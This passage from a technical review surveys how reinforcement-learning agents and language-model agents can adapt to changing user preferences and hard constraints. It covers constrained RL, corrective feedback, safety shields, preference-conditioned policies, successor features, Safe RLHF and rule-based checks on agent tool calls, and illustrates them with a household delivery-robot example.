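The standard model estimated the constraint incorrectly, and the resulting policy exceeded the limit by about a third. The corrected model did nearly as well as if it had been given the true cost. The earlier method, from *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Reddy Chirra and colleagues, 2024), reduces labelling by asking a person only about runs unlike those the agent has already produced. It was far too cautious in this comparison, though Li and colleagues ran the test to evaluate their own method.

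Neither method lets an owner change their mind during a delivery. Reddy Chirra and colleagues collect feedback between rounds of training. Li and colleagues' method took 5 hours, with 1.5 spent learning the initial cost from existing labels and 3.5 spent training the policy and adjusting the cost with new labels. Their two-stage design reduces the labelling needed during training, but the policy still has to be trained for the resulting constraint.

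Li and colleagues also assume that the labels are free of noise and inconsistency. An owner who changes their mind produces inconsistent labels even if every answer was sincere. Suppose the owner preferred the kitchen route in 500 comparisons last month and has preferred the bedroom route in 50 comparisons since. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all 550 gives the bedroom route a 9% probability of being preferred (50/550). The owner would have to choose the bedroom route another 450 times to raise that probability to 50%. Discarding the old answers solves the problem, but only if the developers realise that the owner's preference has changed and don't take the new answers for mistakes.

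### Corrections such as "more to the left"

Comparing whole runs gives the program little information about what to do differently. In *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025), a person instead indicates which way an action should change. In the navigation task, the person says whether the robot's heading is fine or the robot should turn clockwise or anticlockwise.

A second network, the correction module, learns from these answers and adjusts the policy's actions. The policy itself stays as it was. Starting from the policy's proposal a₀, the program repeats

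aₖ₊₁ = aₖ + φ(s, aₖ)

where φ is the correction that the module predicts for action aₖ in state s. It stops when the corrections become negligible or it reaches a maximum number of rounds. When adapting the navigation policy, Schiavi and colleagues set the size of each correction to 2 degrees, so turning the robot by 60 degrees would take about 30 rounds of calculation.

They used the module to teach a simulated four-legged robot which side to pass obstacles on. The original policy passed on the left in 48% of cases, on the right in 48%, and mixed the two in the rest. After about 500 labels, it passed on the chosen side in 96% of cases. Its success rate was 80% before and 83% afterwards. This is good evidence against the complaint that a frozen policy must keep its old ranking, because a module outside the policy changed which of two acceptable behaviours the robot chose.

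The task was favourable, though, because the old policy had plenty of practice at passing on both sides, whereas the delivery robot takes the bedroom route in only 3% of deliveries. In another experiment, Schiavi and colleagues moved their robot to a building with narrow corridors and doorways unlike those in its training. It reached 68% of its goals without corrections and 65% with corrections of up to 60 degrees. When they allowed corrections of up to 180 degrees, success fell to 61% and collisions rose from 4% to 21%. When a route planner supplied the corrections instead of the module, the robot reached 93% of its goals with the 180-degree limit but only 73% with the 60-degree limit. The robot needed large changes of direction, which the module had not learned to make.

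The change of side had to wait until the labels were collected and the module was trained. No outside users took part. Programs gave the feedback in the simulation experiments, and the researchers gave 500 labels themselves in a separate experiment that taught a navigation policy from scratch. This took them less than 40 minutes, or under 5 seconds per label. An owner could do that once, but would be unlikely to repeat it every time their preferences changed.

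Simpler questions take more time in total because training requires more labels. When Schiavi and colleagues trained new policies using only ratings of actions as good or bad, they needed five times as many labels in a billiards game and almost ten times as many in navigation. At 5 seconds per label, 5,000 labels would take about 7 hours.

Developers could reduce the burden for recurring preferences by having a separate module for each. With one module for passing on the left and another for passing on the right, the robot could in principle switch between them from one decision to the next. Schiavi and colleagues trained policies for both sides but did not test switching during a run.

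### Preferences mined from recordings

*EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that infers preferences from recordings of people steering robots by remote control along pavements, without asking the user anything. All the recordings show acceptable behaviour, so the program has no examples of what to avoid. The researchers create some by distorting the recordings, for instance by making the robot drive faster or crowd a pedestrian. They specify only which direction of change is worse, and the program searches for thresholds that separate the real recordings from the distorted ones.

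The result is 17 rules that must hold at every step. One requires a clearance of at least 0.48 metres. Another raises this to 0.6 metres unless the robot detects at least three people around it, so it may pass closer in a crowd. Nukapotula and colleagues use the rules as a shield for policies trained without them. The shield predicts the next five steps for each available action. If the policy's choice would break a rule while a person or vehicle is close, the shield replaces it with the action that satisfies the rules by the widest margin. For example, a path that passes a pedestrian at 0.70 metres satisfies the 0.48-metre rule by 0.22 metres, while one that passes at 0.55 metres satisfies it by only 0.07 metres. The shield chooses the path farther from the pedestrian unless the other rules change which action has the widest margin.

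A shield can therefore rank actions, but this one intervenes only when the policy's chosen action breaks a rule. If the policy passes a pedestrian at 0.55 metres and no other rule forbids it, the shield allows it, even if the pedestrian would have liked more room. The ranking is also based on how comfortably an action satisfies the rules, so it doesn't account for preferences that the rules leave out, such as whether the owner would rather give up the kitchen or the bedroom.

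In a driving simulation, the shield used rules mined from driving logs, cutting collisions from 14 to 4 and slightly raising the overall driving score. In indoor navigation among people, Nukapotula and colleagues tested two policies for 1,839 episodes each, with and without the shield. The last column is the remainder after subtracting successes and collisions.

| Policy | Shield | Reached the goal | Ended in a collision | Ended in another way |
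|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by reinforcement learning | Off | 58.7% | 38.1% | 3.2% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | On | 57.6% | 18.5% | 23.9% |
| Trained by imitation | Off | 32.1% | 30.1% | 37.8% |
| Trained by imitation | On | 32.7% | 5.2% | 62.1% |

The shield removed 82% of avoidable contacts, meaning those the robot could have prevented by stopping, for one policy and 93% for the other. The success rate changed by at most 1.1 percentage points. Nukapotula and colleagues rightly present this as a large gain in safety with almost no downside. The table also suggests that most episodes that no longer ended in a collision still didn't end at the goal. The shield may have held the robot back, or the policy may have been unable to find its way from where the shield left it. In either case, the shield made the policies safer but not more capable, which fits the complaint about lack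 of practice.

The mined rules took effect without retraining the policies, but they were mined beforehand. They also describe how a group of operators drove rather than what one person wants today. No user took part in the tests, and no preference changed during a run. Because the rules are readable, an owner could in principle ask for more room by raising the value 0.48 to 1, but the experiments did not test such edits.

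Nukapotula and colleagues also ran a complete planning system on a wheeled robot in an office, where a simple distance monitor triggered replanning instead of the mined rules. After the robot came too close to something, it typically reissued its navigation goal within 0.22 seconds. Producing a new plan typically took 18 seconds, mostly because of network delays and the language model that wrote the plans.

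### Written instructions for a car

Owners can express their wishes most easily in words. In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested written instructions, such as requests to drive faster or more gently, on a simulated car that had to stay in its lane on an icy road.

Their system works at two speeds. A language model translates the instruction into settings, including how far the car may stray from the centre of its lane and a first estimate of the road's friction. A controller then chooses the steering and acceleration every 0.2 seconds. Let Ψ be the estimated probability that the car will stay within the lane limit for a set time ahead, and let 1 − ε be the required probability. The controller accepts only commands for which

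expected change in Ψ per second ≥ −a (Ψ − (1 − ε))

where a is a number between 0 and 1. With a requirement of 0.90, an a of 0.5 and a current Ψ of 0.96, the probability may fall by at most 0.03 per second. At 0.90 it may not fall at all, and below 0.90 it has to rise. Wang and colleagues prove that if Ψ starts above the requirement, its expected value never drops below it.

In the main test, which Wang and colleagues repeated with three language models, the simulated user asked for aggressive driving in one run and conservative driving in the next. Between the two runs, the average speed fell by 5%, 16% and 18%, and the average distance from the centre of the lane fell by 29%, 51% and 57%. The car stayed within 3 metres of the centre at least 96% of the time in every run. All three systems changed the driving in the right direction, but the size of the change depended heavily on which language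 model interpreted the request.

The system also distinguishes what the user wants from what the user believes. In another test, the user insisted that the icy road was dry. The controller estimated the friction from its own measurements, and the language model received that record before the next run. The true value was between 0.3 and 0.4. One language model lowered its first estimate from 0.90 to 0.56, while another lowered it only to 0.84.

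The new preference took effect only in the next run, because the language model works more slowly than the controller. The instructions came from a prepared list, and the tests measured speed and lane position rather than passenger satisfaction. The controller also planned several steps ahead at every decision instead of using a trained policy, so it could apply a new lane limit as soon as it received one. Wang and colleagues leave the extension to reinforcement learning for future work. Their results show that a system can follow changing preferences, but they are weak evidence about whether a trained agent can.

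The guarantee also has to be achievable from the car's current position. Wang and colleagues tried 108 combinations of road, lane limit and estimator settings with three controllers, and in 71 of them no controller reached a safety probability of 0.3. An instruction that tightens the lane limit can therefore put the car in a situation the proof doesn't cover, just as a robot can already be in the kitchen when a user bans it from there. An instruction can also loosen the limit. One of the aggressive requests on the list was "Reduce safety margin for faster results." If the language model widens the lane limit in response, the guarantee applies to the wider limit, even if the passenger didn't mean that.

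## Training one policy for many limits and preferences

Developers who expect an owner's wishes to change can train a conditioned policy, which takes a cost limit or a set of preference weights as input alongside the state. When the wishes change, someone changes this input, and the policy acts on it at its next decision. However, training takes longer, and the developers have to decide beforehand which wishes the input can express.

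### One policy for many cost limits

Estimates of the best return are safer between trained limits than beyond them. Suppose the owner limits the robot to an average of b kitchen steps per delivery and sets no limit for the bedroom. For b between 0 and 2, the best policy takes the kitchen route in a share b/2 of deliveries, and its expected return is 12 + 2b. A program trained only for limits of 0 and 1 has returns of 12 and 14, and a straight line through them correctly gives 13 for a limit of 0.5. For a limit of 3, the line gives 18, but the best possible return is 16 because the kitchen route has only two kitchen steps.

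Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to neural networks. Their method, CCPO, assumes that the expected future reward splits into two parts:

Q(s, a | b) = ψ(s, a) · z(b)

Q is the expected total after taking action a in state s and then following the best policy for limit b. ψ is a list of numbers that depends only on the state and action, and z is a list of the same length that depends only on the limit. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. In the kitchen example, ψ = (12, 2) and z = (1, b) give 12 + 2b. CCPO makes the same assumption about future cost. It collects data at a few limits, learns both lists, then calculates z for limits where it has no data.

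The policy learns from these estimates. For each of many limits, the program computes improved action probabilities, proportional to

old probability × exp((Q_R − λQ_C) / η)

where Q_R and Q_C are the estimates for reward and cost, λ is the multiplier for that limit, and η controls how far the probabilities can move. This has the same form as the formula for anchored fine-tuning. A network then learns to reproduce the improved probabilities when it receives the state and the limit.

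Yao and colleagues collected data at limits of 20, 40 and 60 and tested the policy at 13 limits from 10 to 70. They compared it with an ordinary constrained algorithm that received the limit as an extra input, and with a weighted blend of the two separately trained policies whose limits were nearest to the requested one. The table gives the average cost above the limit.

| Simulated task | CCPO | Limit as an extra input | Blend of two policies |
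|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 0.59 | 5.32 | 4.50 |
| Car-Circle | 1.60 | 12.18 | 7.84 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.32 | 13.24 | 6.55 |
| Drone-Run | 0.23 | 8.66 | 47.97 |
| Ant-Run | 3.13 | 8.47 | 0.22 |

CCPO exceeded its limits by small amounts, and on four tasks by less than either alternative. On Ant-Run, the blend was safer and earned only about 5% less reward. Blending also works for the delivery robot. Averaging a policy that never goes through the kitchen with one that does so half the time gives exactly the 25% that a limit of 0.5 allows. Blending failed badly on Drone-Run, where averaging two good manoeuvres may not produce a good one. Doubling the number of trained limits reduced the blend's average excess only from 16.72 to 12.49, compared with 0.69 for CCPO, although this comparison leaves out Ant-Run, where the blend did best.

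CCPO has a proven bound on the excess cost, and the bound shrinks as developers train at more limits. The proof relies on the split into ψ and z, and it assumes that z is close to a polynomial and that the trained limits divide the range evenly. The bound doesn't cover limits outside that range, and it allows some excess cost within it.

### Limits as part of a prompt

Other methods treat control like text prediction. A Decision Transformer uses the type of network behind language models to predict the next action from recent states and actions and the reward still to be earned. It learns from recorded runs. When a user enters a high target reward, the network produces actions like those in recordings that achieved such a reward.

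*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) adds a target for cost. A user might ask for 80 points of reward at a cost of at most 10. After each step, the program subtracts the reward earned and the cost incurred from these targets, so the network always receives what remains of both.

The two targets can conflict. If the delivery robot's owner asks for 16 points and no kitchen steps, no recorded run achieves both, and the network might meet either target and miss the other. Liu and colleagues therefore add relabelled copies of good runs to the training data. Here, the program would copy the bedroom run, the best one without kitchen steps, and label it "16 points, no kitchen steps". The network learns to keep to the limit even when that means missing the reward target.

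In tests on five simulated tasks, with costs scaled so that the limit is 1, a Decision Transformer that was only given a cost target had an average cost of 4.42. The full method averaged 0.72 and stayed below 1 on every task, with a slightly lower reward score (83 instead of 86). Without the relabelled copies, the average cost was 1.54. When Liu and colleagues varied the target, the actual cost followed it, but levelled off when the target went beyond anything in the recordings. As with PREFINE, the recordings came from earlier constrained training, in this case with an algorithm whose limit the researchers gradually raised.

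*SaFormer* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used recordings of agents that had ignored cost, and calculated the costs afterwards. The researchers defined cost as the total torque on a simulated robot's joints, and limited it to spare the motors. At each step, SaFormer proposes many actions, and a second network predicts the future cost of each. SaFormer rejects actions whose predicted cost exceeds the remaining budget and, from the rest, takes the one with the highest expected reward.

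Without retraining, SaFormer met 11 of 12 cost limits on a two-legged running robot, but several of the limits were easy to meet. In one of the three sets of recordings, an unconstrained Decision Transformer had a cost of 4,532, just above the four limits, which ranged from 4,490 to 4,526. In another set, the unconstrained model already met the loosest limit. SaFormer missed the tightest limit in that set, with a cost of 4,203 against a limit of 3,928. For limits below those in the recordings, it needed further training on 200 new runs.

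SaFormer needed the step that rejects costly actions to stay within all its limits. In a comparison across three robots and nine limits, it met every limit with this step and exceeded six without it.

### A new limit is not a new cost

A policy conditioned on the kitchen limit can respond at once when the owner relaxes the limit from 0.5 to 0.8. It can't respond to a new limit on the bedroom, because it has no input for one and the training program never counted bedroom steps, so the developers would have to retrain it. CCPO, the Constrained Decision Transformer and SaFormer had the same restriction in their tests, which used one cost that the researchers had defined before training.

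Multi-objective reinforcement learning allows a wider range of requests by giving the agent a separate reward for each objective. A list of weights expresses how much each objective matters, so a preference for fewer kitchen steps becomes a more negative weight on kitchen steps. Developers can store several policies for different trade-offs or train a single policy that takes the weights as an input.

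### Choosing among stored routes

Suppose the developers have stored a policy for each of the robot's three routes and recorded four totals for each.

| Route | Deliveries | Steps | Kitchen steps | Bedroom steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Garden | 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

A route's value is the weighted sum of its totals. The original reward has weights of (20, −1, 0, 0). If the owner now minds the kitchen a lot and the bedroom slightly, the weights might become (20, −1, −4.5, −0.2). The kitchen route would be worth 20 − 4 − 9 = 7, the bedroom route 20 − 8 − 0.6 = 11.4, and the garden route still 8.

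| Weights | Kitchen | Bedroom | Garden | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (20, −1, 0, 0) | 16 | 12 | 8 | Kitchen |
| (20, −1, −4.5, −0.2) | 7 | 11.4 | 8 | Bedroom |
| (20, −1, −5, −2) | 6 | 6 | 8 | Garden |

Each change takes only twelve multiplications and a comparison.

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, developed this approach for tasks in which the reward changes but the environment doesn't. They give the example of an animal that values water or food more depending on whether it is thirsty or hungry. Let φ be the list of features counted at each step, such as kitchen steps, and w the list of weights. The reward for a step is φ · w, and the value of taking action a in state s and then following policy π is

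Q^π(s, a) = ψ^π(s, a) · w

The successor features, ψ^π, are the expected discounted totals of each feature from that point on. A program can learn them the way it learns expected reward, by treating each feature as a reward. They depend on the policy and the environment but not on the weights, so they remain valid when the weights change. *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021) describes each weight as a preference towards its feature.

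The agent then takes the action with the highest estimated value under any of the stored policies, a rule called generalised policy improvement. It chooses again at every step, so it can combine parts of different policies and do better than any one of them. Barreto and colleagues prove that if no estimate is off by more than ε, the agent does at most 2ε / (1 − γ) worse than the best stored policy. With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.1, that limit is 20 points, the whole reward for a delivery.

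Choosing again at each step also helps if the owner changes their mind during a delivery. Suppose the robot is crossing the bedroom when the owner starts to object to it being there. Continuing takes 4 more steps, one of them in the bedroom, while turning back to use the garden takes 15 more, two of them in the bedroom. Continuing is better however strongly the owner objects, and the successor features show this because they count only future steps.

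The chosen policy can be no better than the best one stored. Without a bedroom policy, the robot would go through the garden under the weights (20, −1, −4.5, −0.2), for a value of 8 instead of 11.4.

Weights also can't express every reasonable preference. Suppose a fourth route takes 10 steps, one of them in the kitchen. With a penalty of v per kitchen step, it is worth 10 − v. The average of the kitchen and garden routes is worth 12 − v, so for any v, at least one of those two is better than the fourth. But the fourth route is the right one for an owner who wants the fastest route with at most one kitchen step per delivery and none in the bedroom. *Adaptive Alignment* (Harland, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) mentions thresholds and strict orders of priority as alternatives to simple weights. A program could apply such a rule to the stored totals, but only if the fourth route is among the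 stored policies, and training with weights alone would give the agent no reason to learn it.

### A complaint about something nobody measured

Now the owner complains about noise. The robot is quiet on the kitchen tiles but loud on the bedroom's wooden floor and on the garden gravel. With the weights (20, −1, −4.5, −0.2) and a new penalty of 2 per noisy step, the values should be:

| Route | Value before the complaint | Noisy steps | Value with noise |
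|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Bedroom | 11.4 | 3 | 5.4 |
| Garden | 8 | 10 | −12 |

The robot should switch to the kitchen, but it keeps using the bedroom because it doesn't count noisy steps in its totals. If the developers already knew how loud each route was, they could adjust the other weights to produce the same ranking in this small house. That workaround would fail if someone laid a rug in the bedroom and made that route quieter.

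The developers can add a noise count to the totals without training new policies. They can fit a microphone, run each stored policy once and count the noisy steps. The runs take 24 steps in all. In a larger problem, a network would have to learn the new successor feature from many recordings, but the policies could stay as they are.

Still, nobody trained any of these policies to be quiet. Suppose the robot makes no noise on the wooden floor at half speed. The bedroom route would then take 11 steps, 6 of them in the bedroom, and be worth 20 − 11 − 1.2 = 7.8. This beats the kitchen route's 7, but the robot can't choose the quiet version until somebody trains it to slow down.

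More detailed totals can prevent some of these gaps. If the program counts visits to every cell of the floor plan separately, it can evaluate any later complaint about a place, but not one about noise, which the counts don't record. Girstl and colleagues use counts of this kind, called successor representations, as the basis for their faster alternative to retraining.

*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that performance guarantees are possible even when the features can't express the new reward exactly, though the guarantees can't be strong if the missing part is large. If noise can lower the value of any route by at most δ, ignoring it can lose up to δ in value. Here the robot loses 1.6 points by staying with the bedroom route.

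### Covering the whole range of preferences

Storing a policy for every preference soon becomes impractical as objectives are added. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, note that 100 sample points for each of n objectives require 100ⁿ samples, or 100 million for four objectives. A single network that takes the preference weights as an input can share what it learns between similar preferences, but it may learn to respond to only some of them.

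Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, traced this failure partly to hindsight relabelling, a popular way to reuse training data. The method was first used for agents that have to reach a goal. If a robot sets out for the study but ends up in the garden, the recording still shows how to reach the garden, so the program changes the goal in the recording to the garden and trains on it. Some researchers have done the same with preferences, replacing the requested weights with weights that match the trade-off the agent achieved.

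However, an agent can achieve a trade-off and still perform badly. One of the test robots, a one-legged hopper, has to balance speed against energy use. Early in training it falls over after a few steps, and relabelling treats this result as what the user wanted. Similarly, if an untrained delivery robot keeps ending up in the kitchen by accident, relabelling turns every request for the garden into a request for the kitchen. The network then isn't trained on weights that favour the garden.

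Bonin and colleagues tested relabelling with four algorithms on nine simulated tasks. It reduced performance in 19 of the 36 combinations, improved it in one and made no clear difference in 16. In the 19 combinations where performance fell, relabelling lowered the policy's value by more than 10% for an average of 69% of preferences.

Ordinary training statistics wouldn't have revealed the problem. In 34 of the 36 combinations, the critic's prediction errors were smaller on the relabelled preferences than on the requested ones. The critic was getting better at predicting the few trade-offs it was repeatedly trained on. Developers therefore need to test a conditioned policy across the whole range of weights, as well as checking that training has stabilised.

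Bonin and colleagues repaired most of the damage by mixing 75% of the requested weights with 25% of the achieved ones. This restored 16 of the 19 harmed combinations and cut the neglected share from 69% to 6%, though one combination that relabelling had not affected became worse. Relabelling only half the records also did no harm on the hopper task, which they examined most closely. The damage thus comes from replacing nearly all the requested preferences, not from conditioning a policy on weights. All the tests used two or three objectives, so the results may not hold for a household's longer list.

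They also found an error in the usual relabelling formula that affects preferences such as "fewer kitchen steps". The formula replaces negative values with zero, and costs are negative rewards. On four tasks with an energy cost, 86% to 100% of the relabelled preferences became uninformative, and the agent in effect learned to ignore the cost. The results above use a corrected formula.

### Preferences left out of training

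Yang and colleagues tested how well a conditioned policy performs on preference weights missing from its training data. They trained a large network, FP2, on recordings of simulated robots, holding back the 30% of recordings that covered certain regions of preferences. They tested it on those regions before and after 1,000 further training updates on good runs from the same regions. The table shows the hypervolume, a standard score that rises when the policy achieves better trade-offs or a wider spread of them. Its scale differs between tasks.

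| Task | New network, 1,000 updates | FP2, no further training | FP2, 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5.04 | 5.70 | 5.83 |
| HalfCheetah | 4.00 | 5.69 | 5.73 |
| Hopper | 0.91 | 1.95 | 1.89 |
| Walker2d | 4.80 | 4.87 | 5.05 |
| Swimmer | 2.79 | 3.03 | 3.09 |
| Hopper, three objectives | 2.13 | 3.63 | 3.66 |

FP2 did nearly as well without further training as with it, and on the two-objective Hopper task it did slightly better without it. This is encouraging for real-time changes, because a robot can use new weights at once but can't fit 1,000 updates between two decisions. The updates also need recordings of good behaviour under the new preference, and an owner who has just changed their mind won't have any.

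The network followed the weights more closely on some tasks than on others. Before further training, the match between requested and achieved trade-offs, on a scale from 0 to 1, was at least 0.85 on five tasks but only 0.54 on the two-objective Hopper task. Further training raised the Hopper score to 0.60.

FP2 also accepts short descriptions such as "run aggressively" or "run economically", which came from fixed templates. Removing these descriptions changed performance only slightly on most tasks, while removing the numerical weights clearly reduced it. Both kinds of input refer to objectives already measured in the recordings, so a complaint about noise would be as hard for FP2 to handle as for the delivery robot.

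### Finding the weights from a user's reactions

Harland and colleagues propose that the agent infer changes in a user's preferences from facial expressions, sounds and other reactions, because the user is unlikely to announce that a step in the bedroom now carries a penalty of 0.2 points. It would start with a default policy, watch how the user responds, adjust its estimate of the weights and switch to the stored policy that fits them best. It could also keep a separate profile for each member of a household.

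The proposal includes no experiments, and its main difficulty is working out what a reaction refers to. One suggested formula changes the weight of each objective in proportion to the strength of the reaction and the gap between the observed result and the ideal one. Suppose the owner frowns after a delivery. The robot took 8 steps when it could have taken 4, and 3 of the 8 were in the bedroom, when ideally none would have been. The formula would adjust both weights, even if the owner objected only to the steps in the bedroom or was frowning at the parcel.

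The agent also cannot react until it has done something unwelcome. Harland and colleagues acknowledge that its behaviour will always lag behind the user's preferences, and recommend combining the method with attempts to predict them. They also suggest moving gradually between neighbouring policies, which feels steadier to the user but delays large changes.

If the owner frowns whichever route the robot takes, the cause may be something missing from its list of objectives, such as noise. The robot still couldn't identify the cause, but the repeated frowns would give its developers a reason to ask.

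### Adding a shield for hard rules

No setting of the weights makes the kitchen strictly forbidden. With the weights (20, −1, −4.5, −0.2), the robot normally chooses the bedroom. If someone locks the bedroom and rain lengthens the garden route to 14 steps, the kitchen becomes the best choice again, with 7 points against 6 for the garden. This is the right behavior if avoiding the kitchen is a preference, but not if it is a hard rule.

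A very large penalty can't replace a ban. Many conditioned policies use weights whose absolute values sum to 1, so a kitchen penalty of 1,000 would leave the delivery reward with only about 2% of the total weight. Small errors in the network could then outweigh that reward, and training may have included few examples with such extreme weights. A cost limit of zero can't replace a ban either, because the network only approximates the policy for that limit and the agent may still occasionally enter the kitchen.

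Developers can also add constraints to successor features. *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) expresses a new constraint as weights on features that the program already counts. It estimates the constraint's multiplier from the stored policies, so the agent doesn't have to train on the new task first. For a limit of 0.5 kitchen steps, the three stored routes give the correct multiplier of 2. As in Lagrangian training, however, the correct multiplier alone doesn't stop the robot from using the kitchen every time.

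Feng and colleagues warn that choosing the best stored policy in the ordinary way doesn't guarantee that the agent will meet a constraint. In their simulations, their method visited unsafe states less often than the alternatives, though it didn't necessarily avoid them entirely. The multiplier estimate also assumes that some mixture of the stored policies satisfies the constraint. If the developers had stored only the kitchen and bedroom routes, no mixture could avoid both rooms.

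A shield can supply the missing guarantee if its model is accurate. The weights then only need to express preferences, because the shield enforces the hard rules. A conditioned policy that outputs action probabilities can use an ordinary pre-shield. SaFormer also rejects actions, but it relies on a learned prediction of cost, so it can let a forbidden action through when the prediction is wrong.

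The two parts can work badly together if the shield only blocks single actions. Suppose the kitchen is forbidden, the weights are still (20, −1, 0, 0), and the robot starts one step from the kitchen door. The kitchen route has the highest value and the shield permits the step towards the door, so the robot takes that step. At the door, the shield blocks the next step and the robot turns back. The kitchen route then has the highest value again, so the robot could go back and forth forever.

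Successor features can solve this problem because they include the two kitchen steps ahead on the kitchen route. The program can choose only among stored policies whose remaining totals include no forbidden steps. The robot then takes the bedroom route on its first delivery and earns 12 points. The original policy earned only 11 with the same shield and needed further training to approach 12. With a conditioned network, developers can try to get the same effect by raising the kitchen penalty, within the trained range, when they switch on the shield.

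A new rule can still force the robot onto routes it has hardly practised. Developers could reduce this risk by imposing random bans during training, so that the policy learns to deliver parcels when its usual route is closed. They would also have to combine bans, since a robot that has practised with only the kitchen or only the bedroom closed may never have needed to go through the garden.

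## Constraints and changing preferences in language models

A language model can also be a policy. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next piece of text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as an email account or a web browser. The model writes a tool call, for instance to send an email, and an ordinary program carries it out.

Suppose a user connects such an agent to their mailbox and says, "Do not send email without asking me." The developers could train the model to comply, which is like retraining the delivery robot. They could have a program check each tool call before it runs, which is like shielding the robot. Or they could leave the request in the text that the model reads, which makes the model a conditioned policy with the user's sentence as its extra input.

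### Fine-tuning with a separate cost for harm

Developers often train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A single comparison mixes helpfulness with harmlessness, so *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated the two. Its annotators labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, then ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall judgement.

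The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. A separate cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, so that harmful answers get costs above zero and harmless ones get costs below zero. Dai and colleagues wanted

C(y, x) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every answer y

This is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

E[ C(y, x) ] + d ≤ 0

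A larger d makes the limit stricter. Like the limit that protects the kitchen tiles, this one allows exceptions, because it applies to the average cost. If nine answers have a cost of −1 each and a tenth has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, which meets the limit when d is 0. Training alternates between updating the model and updating a multiplier, as in PPO-Lagrangian.

Dai and colleagues started from a small chat model, Alpaca-7B, and ran three rounds of labelling and training. On their test prompts, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the final model more helpful. They tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the multiplier. The method covers single questions and answers, not longer conversations.

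If the developers add a fifteenth category of harm, annotators have to recheck the answers they had labelled safe, the cost model has to be trained on the new labels, and the language model needs more fine-tuning and another round of tests. Separating helpfulness from harm lets the developers keep the helpfulness rankings and the reward model. Removing a category takes similar work, because the cost model combines all the categories into one number. If only d changes, the labels remain valid, but the language model still needs more training.

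Most later methods change the constraint or the training method, so they don't remove this work. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes three of them. HC-RLHF requires the model to meet its limit with high confidence, RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average, and SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the original scheme to models that handle images, while *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) handles several limits at once and is designed to settle on one policy instead of cycling as in the kitchen example.

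*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* proposes LARA, a method that freezes the language model and sets the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text. Developers could therefore tighten a limit without retraining the model. To limit a new kind of harm, they would presumably still need a cost model that recognises it.

### Learning a constraint from text

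Developers could skip the relabelling if a program could turn a written rule directly into a cost function. In *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) include this step in their framework, but in their experiment they learn the cost function from good and bad examples instead.

The agent reads sentences such as "You are in room (2, 1)" and crosses a 5×5 grid to the opposite corner. One room is dangerous, and the researchers add a second after 100 rounds of training. The table shows results for agents based on DistilBERT, a small language model, after this change.

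| Cost function | Reached the goal safely | Average violations per run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 2.18 |
| Learned from examples | 20.0% | 0 |
| Written by hand | 90.0% | 0.04 |

The zero in the middle row is weak evidence that the method works, because an agent that stays in a safe corner breaks no rules. The spread across the ten trials fits two in which the agent always reached the goal and eight in which it never did. The agents also adapted to the change through further training, on new examples that took the second dangerous room into account, rather than during use. In a simpler version of the experiment, the learned constraint was a table of probabilities, which is harder for a user to edit than a sentence.

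### Checking each tool call

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, leave the model as it is and check its actions against rules written in a small programming language. The email rule could read:

```
rule @ask_before_email
trigger SendEmail
check True
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule. The check lists conditions that must all be true, and this rule has none beyond the event itself. Wang and colleagues' own example is a rule for money transfers, under which the user is asked only if the recipient is not a verified family member.

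AgentSpec can apply rules before an action, after an action returns its result, and when the agent declares its task finished. The email rule has to apply before the action, since the user can't approve a message that has already gone out. When an action breaks a rule, AgentSpec can stop the task, ask the user, or carry out a predefined action. It can also tell the model about the violation and have it propose something else, but this relies on the same judgement that produced the forbidden action.

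In the first test, a programming agent received 750 risky instructions, 30 for each of 25 kinds of risk, and made 422 attempts to run a program. The rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. Wang and colleagues report over 90%, which fits these counts only after excluding two kinds of risk for which the agent's code did not contain the requested flaw. The researchers, acting as the user, allowed 58 of the flagged programs to run because they found them harmless.

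In the second test, a simulated household robot without rules carried out up to 79% of hazardous tasks, depending on the hazard. With AgentSpec it carried out none, and its success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. In a third test, a simulated car obeyed the traffic rules in all eight scenarios. But the researchers had written the rules for the kinds of risk in the tests, so these results are weak evidence of how AgentSpec would handle unforeseen risks.

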